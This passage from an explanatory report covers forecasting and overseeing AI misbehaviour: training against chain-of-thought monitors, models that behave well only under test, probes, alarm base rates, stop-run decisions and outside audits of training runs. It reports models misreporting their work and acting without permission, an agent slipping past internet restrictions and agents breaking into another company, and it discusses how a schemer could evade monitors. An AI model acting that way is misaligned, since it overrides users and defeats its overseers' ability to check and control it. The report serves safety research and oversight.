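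The pressure can also be indirect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good may change the reasoning too. If developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks, fix those flaws and train again, they gradually select for models whose hacks the monitor misses, even if no run includes the monitor's output in its reward.

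### The dispute over training against monitors

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in the post on training against monitors, thinks a blanket ban on training on a model's internals is unjustified. All alignment training rewards an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, usually whether an answer looks good to a judge. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on answers but forbid training on internals, and thinks the right policy depends on facts researchers have not yet established. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals. For example, training could target whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed.

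The post tentatively agrees with Nanda. It argues that current models learned to be mostly helpful and honest from this kind of training, and that strong, varied monitors may leave little room for hidden misbehaviour. However, much of the evidence that current models are honest comes from tests and monitoring whose reliability is in question, which weakens the first argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream approaches to alignment, objects that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz would train only on a model's final output, and never on its reasoning or on the results of any technique for examining how it reached that output. The alignment researcher John Wentworth extends the objection to outputs, because rewarding answers that look good also rewards bad answers that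 look good.

Both sides accept that training of this kind can reduce visible misbehaviour. They disagree about how much becomes invisible, which was a third in the example above. This share probably depends on the monitor and the model. If honest work earns nearly as much reward as cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by working honestly and lose little reward, but hidden cheating may be the only way to earn the reward when the task is impossible to do honestly.

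A partial compromise is to use some indicators in training and hold out others to check the result. *Loss of Oversight* recommends holding out the most informative and fragile indicators, and choosing ones that don't fail for the same reasons as those used in training. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought would not meet this second condition.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage requires no monitor and no labels. It improved monitorability in three models after researchers had deliberately made their reasoning less revealing, in one case by training against a monitor. But reasoning that predicts the output well may not disclose the model's motive. If a harmful output looks harmless, reasoning that fits it may look harmless too.

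### What could break the tie

Internal activations can distinguish a model that behaves well only in tests from one that always behaves well, if the two compute something different during a test. The second model may also recognise the test, so the overseer has to show that the recognition changes what a model does, for instance by suppressing it in the activations and repeating the test.

Suppose a probe flags 80% of models like B and 10% of models like A. If it doesn't flag a model, that result multiplies the odds that the model is like A by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so odds of 6 to 1 become 27 to 1. Running the same probe again adds little evidence, because its errors will probably repeat. The two rates must come from models whose real dispositions are known, and the probes that worked on models told to lie were much less accurate on models trained to lie. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open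 problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour and not just behaviour under test.

The training history instead changes the odds that the overseer starts with. If the logs show that the model once cheated often, and that cheating was no longer detected soon after the developer began penalising flagged behaviour, B should start with a higher probability than after a run with no such episode. If an early checkpoint behaved well before the model could recognise tests, that favours A, provided nothing in later training rewarded hidden misbehaviour.

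This assumes that similar histories produce similar dispositions, and that the overseer has learned the connection from models whose behaviour outside tests is known. The dataset forecaster with four signals doesn't meet the second condition, because it was trained on models' answers to test questions. If some of those models held back from misbehaving during the tests, its forecasts will miss the same misbehaviour in new models.

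Realistic conditions break the tie by removing the cues that B depends on. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, and I the information that everything the model can observe gives about whether it is in a test (measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, with tests and real use equally likely). Then

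V ≤ √(2I)

If the model's best guess is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1, so the rate of misbehaviour in use can exceed the rate in tests by at most 10 percentage points. That limit would be reassuring about B, which misbehaves in 20% of uses, but would help little with a failure that matters at a rate of 1 in 10,000. To keep the gap to 1 in 10,000 this way, the model's best guess would have to be right at most 50.005% of the time.

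One automated judge rated replayed conversations as close to real use, but the model being tested may notice cues that the judge misses. The tasks themselves can also differ from real use. If real users make requests that never occur in the tests, those requests are a cue that the model is not being tested, and making the tests more realistic in style doesn't remove it. Some conditions, such as a real opportunity to do serious damage, are too dangerous to include in a test.

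The remaining approach is to predict which motives a training process will produce. In developmental cognitive interpretability, a research agenda with this aim, researchers describe a model by a small set of motives or values, work out how each stage of training changes them, and use the result to predict behaviour in new situations.

Its proponents have tested the idea on small agents in mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, and then to reach a different one. Afterwards they placed two objects in the same maze and recorded which one the agent chose. Agents trained on red diamonds, for example, often went for other red objects. With 24 combinations of shape and colour there are 276 possible pairs, but 24 numbers, one value v for each combination, predicted the choices well:

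P(agent chooses i over j) = e^(vᵢ) / (e^(vᵢ) + e^(vⱼ))

If a red cross has a value of 2 and a blue cross a value of 1, the agent chooses the red one 73% of the time. The researchers then predicted these values from the sequence of training tasks alone, and used them to predict the choices of agents trained on held-out sequences.

This would help distinguish A from B if motives develop regularly enough that a rule learned on some systems holds for similar ones with new training recipes. Their predicted test results would still be the same, but the rule would show which one the training was more likely to produce. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a rule for language models. The maze agents were also an easier case, because an agent that prefers red shows it as soon as a maze contains two colours, whereas B never shows its preference in a test.

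## Using forecasts to make oversight decisions

An overseer who has a forecast still has to decide what to do about it. Let p be the forecast probability of harm, H the harm that an action would avert, and C the cost of the action. On average, acting is worthwhile when

pH > C

which means that p has to exceed a threshold of C/H. Suppose that stopping a training run costs 100 units in wasted computing and delay, and that a run that goes bad does 1,000 units of harm. If stopping averts all of this harm, the threshold is 10%. If it averts only half, perhaps because an earlier model with the same fault is already in use, the threshold rises to 20%.

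A fuller test averts no harm by itself, so it is worth running only if the result could change the decision. Suppose a test costs 2 units and flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, and the overseer stops every run it flags. The overseer then has three choices:

| Choice | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000p | below 0.9% |
| Test, and stop if the test flags the run | 7 + 185p | between 0.9% and 50% |
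| Stop at once | 100 | above 50% |

The total loss from testing is the sum of the resources the test uses, the losses from the stops it causes and the harm from the bad runs it misses. Because the test uses few resources, the overseer should run it even when the risk of a bad run is 1%, although stopping the run at that risk would be wasteful. Delaying a release loses substantial revenue and keeps users waiting for improvements, so it needs a higher risk threshold than testing does. When the risk is above 50%, the test misses too many bad runs to be worth waiting for.

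The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposal for an alert that contacts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected reinforcement learning run. A pause does little harm if the run can resume from a checkpoint, so a fairly weak warning can justify it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This reverses the usual default, because the run stops unless someone can show that the risk is low enough.

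The rule requires calibrated probabilities, since a forecaster can rank runs perfectly and still give a 5% chance when the true chance is 15%. The harm H is usually even less certain than the probability. Two people who accept the same 5% forecast will disagree about stopping the run if one puts the harm at 1,000 units and the other at 10,000, and a better forecast of behaviour will not settle their disagreement.

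### What an alarm means when danger is rare

An alarm is less likely to be correct when danger is rare, as the earlier scoring example showed. Nghiem and colleagues tested a trait monitor that missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. About 98% of its alarms were correct in that test, where 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous.

Now suppose that only 1% of checkpoints are dangerous and the error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 checkpoints, the monitor catches about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 198 false alarms. About 33% of its 296 alarms are therefore correct.

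Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.982/0.020, or about 49, whatever the odds were before. With the costs in the earlier example, the best response to the same alarm changes as danger becomes rarer:

| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms | Cheapest response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 98% | Stop |
| 1% | 33% | Test |
| 0.1% | 5% | Test |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | Continue |

The monitor is useful even when two thirds of its alarms are false. At a base rate of 1%, a checkpoint that it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being dangerous. The overseer can run the full test on the 296 flagged checkpoints instead of all 10,000 and miss about two dangerous ones at this stage.

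These calculations treat the error rates as exact, but five false alarms among 251 safe checkpoints are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.6%, so at a base rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are correct could be from 18% to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, and because the error rates changed when the training method did. The base rate has to come from another source, such as the record of similar runs or a forecast made from the training data.

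### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The public never used the model, so nobody will find out whether OpenAI spared its users a bad model or withheld one that would have behaved acceptably in ordinary use.

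Decisions like this also distort a forecaster's record. In the scoring example, 15 of the 20 runs rated 0.8 went bad, as did 5 of the 80 rated 0.1. If the overseer stops the 20 high-risk runs, only the other 80 can be scored. The forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.060, slightly worse than the 0.059 from always forecasting the average rate of bad runs among those 80. Its AUROC is 0.5, since all 80 runs have the same forecast. The forecaster therefore looks useless, even though its forecasts helped the overseer prevent 15 bad runs. Its scores would be the same if none of the stopped runs would have gone bad.

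The replay forecasts have this problem too, because Williams and colleagues could score them only for models that OpenAI released. Nobody has checked whether replays are as accurate for a model bad enough to withhold. Milder responses can also make it unclear whether a warning was right. If a developer filters a dataset or changes a training recipe because of a forecast and the run goes well, the good result doesn't show whether the change worked or there was nothing to fix.

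After stopping a training run, a developer can check the forecast by continuing to train a copy of the model in isolation. If the forecast was about the next 1,000 steps, training the copy for 1,000 steps shows whether the predicted behaviour appears in tests. This uses the computing power that stopping was meant to save. To use less, the developer could do this for only some of the stopped runs or train a smaller model, though the smaller model may not fail in the same way. Isolation can also fail. Shortly before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. An isolated copy also can't show how the model would have behaved with real users.

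A developer can instead record forecasts and keep them from the people who make the decisions. OpenAI did something close to this with its frozen forecasts for GPT-5.4. Every run or release then goes ahead as it would have done anyway, and the developer scores every forecast. But the developer also ignores some correct warnings. That is acceptable when the warning is about needless requests for confirmation, but not when the model might delete its users' data.

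Scoring only the runs that the overseer allows to proceed adds no losses, but it produces the distorted record described above. Some randomness in these decisions would reduce the distortion. Suppose the overseer normally stops runs with a forecast risk above 10%. With the figures used earlier, letting a run with a 12% forecast proceed loses 120 units on average and stopping it loses 100, a difference of only 20 units. At a forecast of 80%, the difference would be 700. The overseer could therefore let a random quarter of the borderline runs proceed and count each of them four times in the scores. This would test the forecasts near the threshold, where small errors change decisions, but it would provide no evidence about the runs with the highest forecasts. A borderline run could also still do the full 1,000 units of harm, so this method too is suitable only for harms that a developer can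 tolerate and repair.

### Publishing forecasts before the outcome

Outsiders can trust a forecaster's record only if they know that nobody left out the failures or changed the forecasts afterwards. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post by Alan Chan for the research organisation GovAI, proposes requiring developers to predict test results before anyone runs the tests. In Chan's main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator for approval. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs and describes them to the developer. The developer, working in a monitored environment where it can't run the tests, predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then compares the predictions with what the model does.

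A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new conditions, so its safety claims deserve less trust. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. This comparison matters because the predictions Chan proposes are yes-or-no answers, and a developer can look accurate by always giving the more common answer.

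Underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more damage than overestimating it, so a regulator might want to penalise underestimates more. Chan warns that this would encourage developers to overestimate. For example, if the regulator uses a Brier score but multiplies the squared error by four when the ability turns out to be present, a developer who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by stating 31%. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind the predictions or penalising consistent overestimation. It would be simpler to ask for probabilities, score them with the ordinary Brier score, and allow for the difference in damage when setting the threshold for action.

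Chan also doubts that making predictions is always worth the effort. A developer who is unsure how its results generalise could run a wider range of tests instead. If everyone predicts equally badly, individual scores will not help a regulator decide whom to trust. The first objection is weaker for behaviour after release, because no set of tests can fully cover it.

OpenAI publishes forecasts of that behaviour in its 2026 system cards and can check them against real conversations after release. However, OpenAI chooses the categories, makes the forecasts, runs the graders and holds the conversations needed for scoring. Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public chats such as WildChat, but they depend on OpenAI for the real rates.

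Published forecasts would be more informative if each came with a frozen grader, a scoring date and the forecast from a "no change" baseline. An outside auditor could hold forecasts that are too sensitive to publish, such as those about help with weapons, and release the scores later.

### Whether internal evidence can persuade

A suspicious probe reading may be enough to justify a quick test. Withdrawing a model is more disruptive and usually needs the agreement of people who know nothing about the probe. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince them by itself.

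Redwood, an AI safety research group, imagines a component trained to report honestly what a model predicts will happen. The component reports that a proposed action will have very bad consequences that are unlikely to be accidental, but people who study the action can't see how it would do harm, even with an explanation. Redwood thinks this report would not trigger a strong response, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It expects the same if a deception probe fires more often when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. To justify a strong response, the evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

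This argument is about whether a probe's evidence would persuade people, and the probe may be right even if it doesn't. Redwood accepts several uses for such a probe. It can help researchers find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, although enough searching could probably make any model look bad. If a model has sabotaged some research, evidence from its internals can support or weaken the view that it did so because it is dangerously misaligned. Employees who believe the evidence can tighten their controls. A company can also commit in advance, even by contract, to respond to a certain reading, so that the response doesn't depend on persuading people afterwards. OpenAI's proposal to set blocking thresholds for test recognition is roughly this kind of commitment, since recognising a test is not in itself misconduct.

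One reader replied that interpretability researchers should treat the argument as a challenge to communicate better, so that decision-makers understand what a suspicious probe reading means and why it is alarming. Behaviour can also be misleading. Nghiem and colleagues monitored activations instead of written answers partly because models may adjust their answers when they are being evaluated. Redwood acknowledges that, under its position, a model can get away with harmful actions that are too subtle for people to understand even with AI assistance, because they leave no evidence that would persuade anyone.

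Scored forecasts could partly close this gap. Redwood accepts internal evidence that has fairly direct support from behaviour, for example when malign reasoning decoded from a model also predicts what it does. If a model later misbehaved openly in 45 of the last 50 runs that a probe flagged, a board member can check that record without understanding activations. The record would still provide little reassurance about a model that successfully hides its misbehaviour, because correct forecasts of hidden misbehaviour could not be confirmed.

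### Who may examine a training run

The developer owns most of the evidence behind these forecasts and also bears the burden of acting on a warning. In June, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) explained why outsiders may need more than results from finished models. If future models misbehaved much less often in tests, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Checking whether they had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

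Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July, calls for outsiders to examine how a model developed during training. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers don't want), argues that a finished schemer can escape detection if it chooses carefully when to act and its reasoning is hard to interpret. An earlier checkpoint might still reveal the problem. Apollo describes three kinds of access:

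| Access | What the outsider examines | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and raw chains of thought from intermediate checkpoints | A competitor could train on the text if it leaked in bulk |
| Data inspection | Fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | The outsider learns valuable methods and can't unlearn them |
| Process review | A record of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed | Small, since the developer can redact the record |

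Data inspection can show whether a model schemed on its actual training tasks and earned rewards for it, which would mean that training was reinforcing the behaviour. Checkpoint tests can reveal worrying scheming, but not whether training rewarded it. A process review helps to interpret a clean result, because repeatedly adding data to correct alarming reasoning may have much the same effect as training directly against the chain of thought. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

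Developers could run an outsider's tests on their own checkpoints immediately. For deeper inspections, Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints. The work can happen during training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo is uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to run such assessments itself. It does not expect regulation to require these assessments in time.

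Four months later, Apollo got much of the access it had asked for. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions, which covers parts of all three kinds of access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within agreed limits.

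OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers may therefore see a conclusion without the evidence for it, but they should at least learn that something is missing.

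Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo needs approval for substantive conversations with staff outside an agreed list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

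Limited time can weaken an assessment as much as limited access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI and had six days on site. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

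The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, promises outside scrutiny more widely. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, single-page agreement with four layers of controls and audits: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board review. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

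Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) still described the hiring as a future step. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells audits of AI systems.

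None of these published commitments requires a company to forecast its models' behaviour or have its forecasts scored. The dates agreed in December also do not specify whether an auditor will see checkpoints and training data or only check that the promised controls exist.
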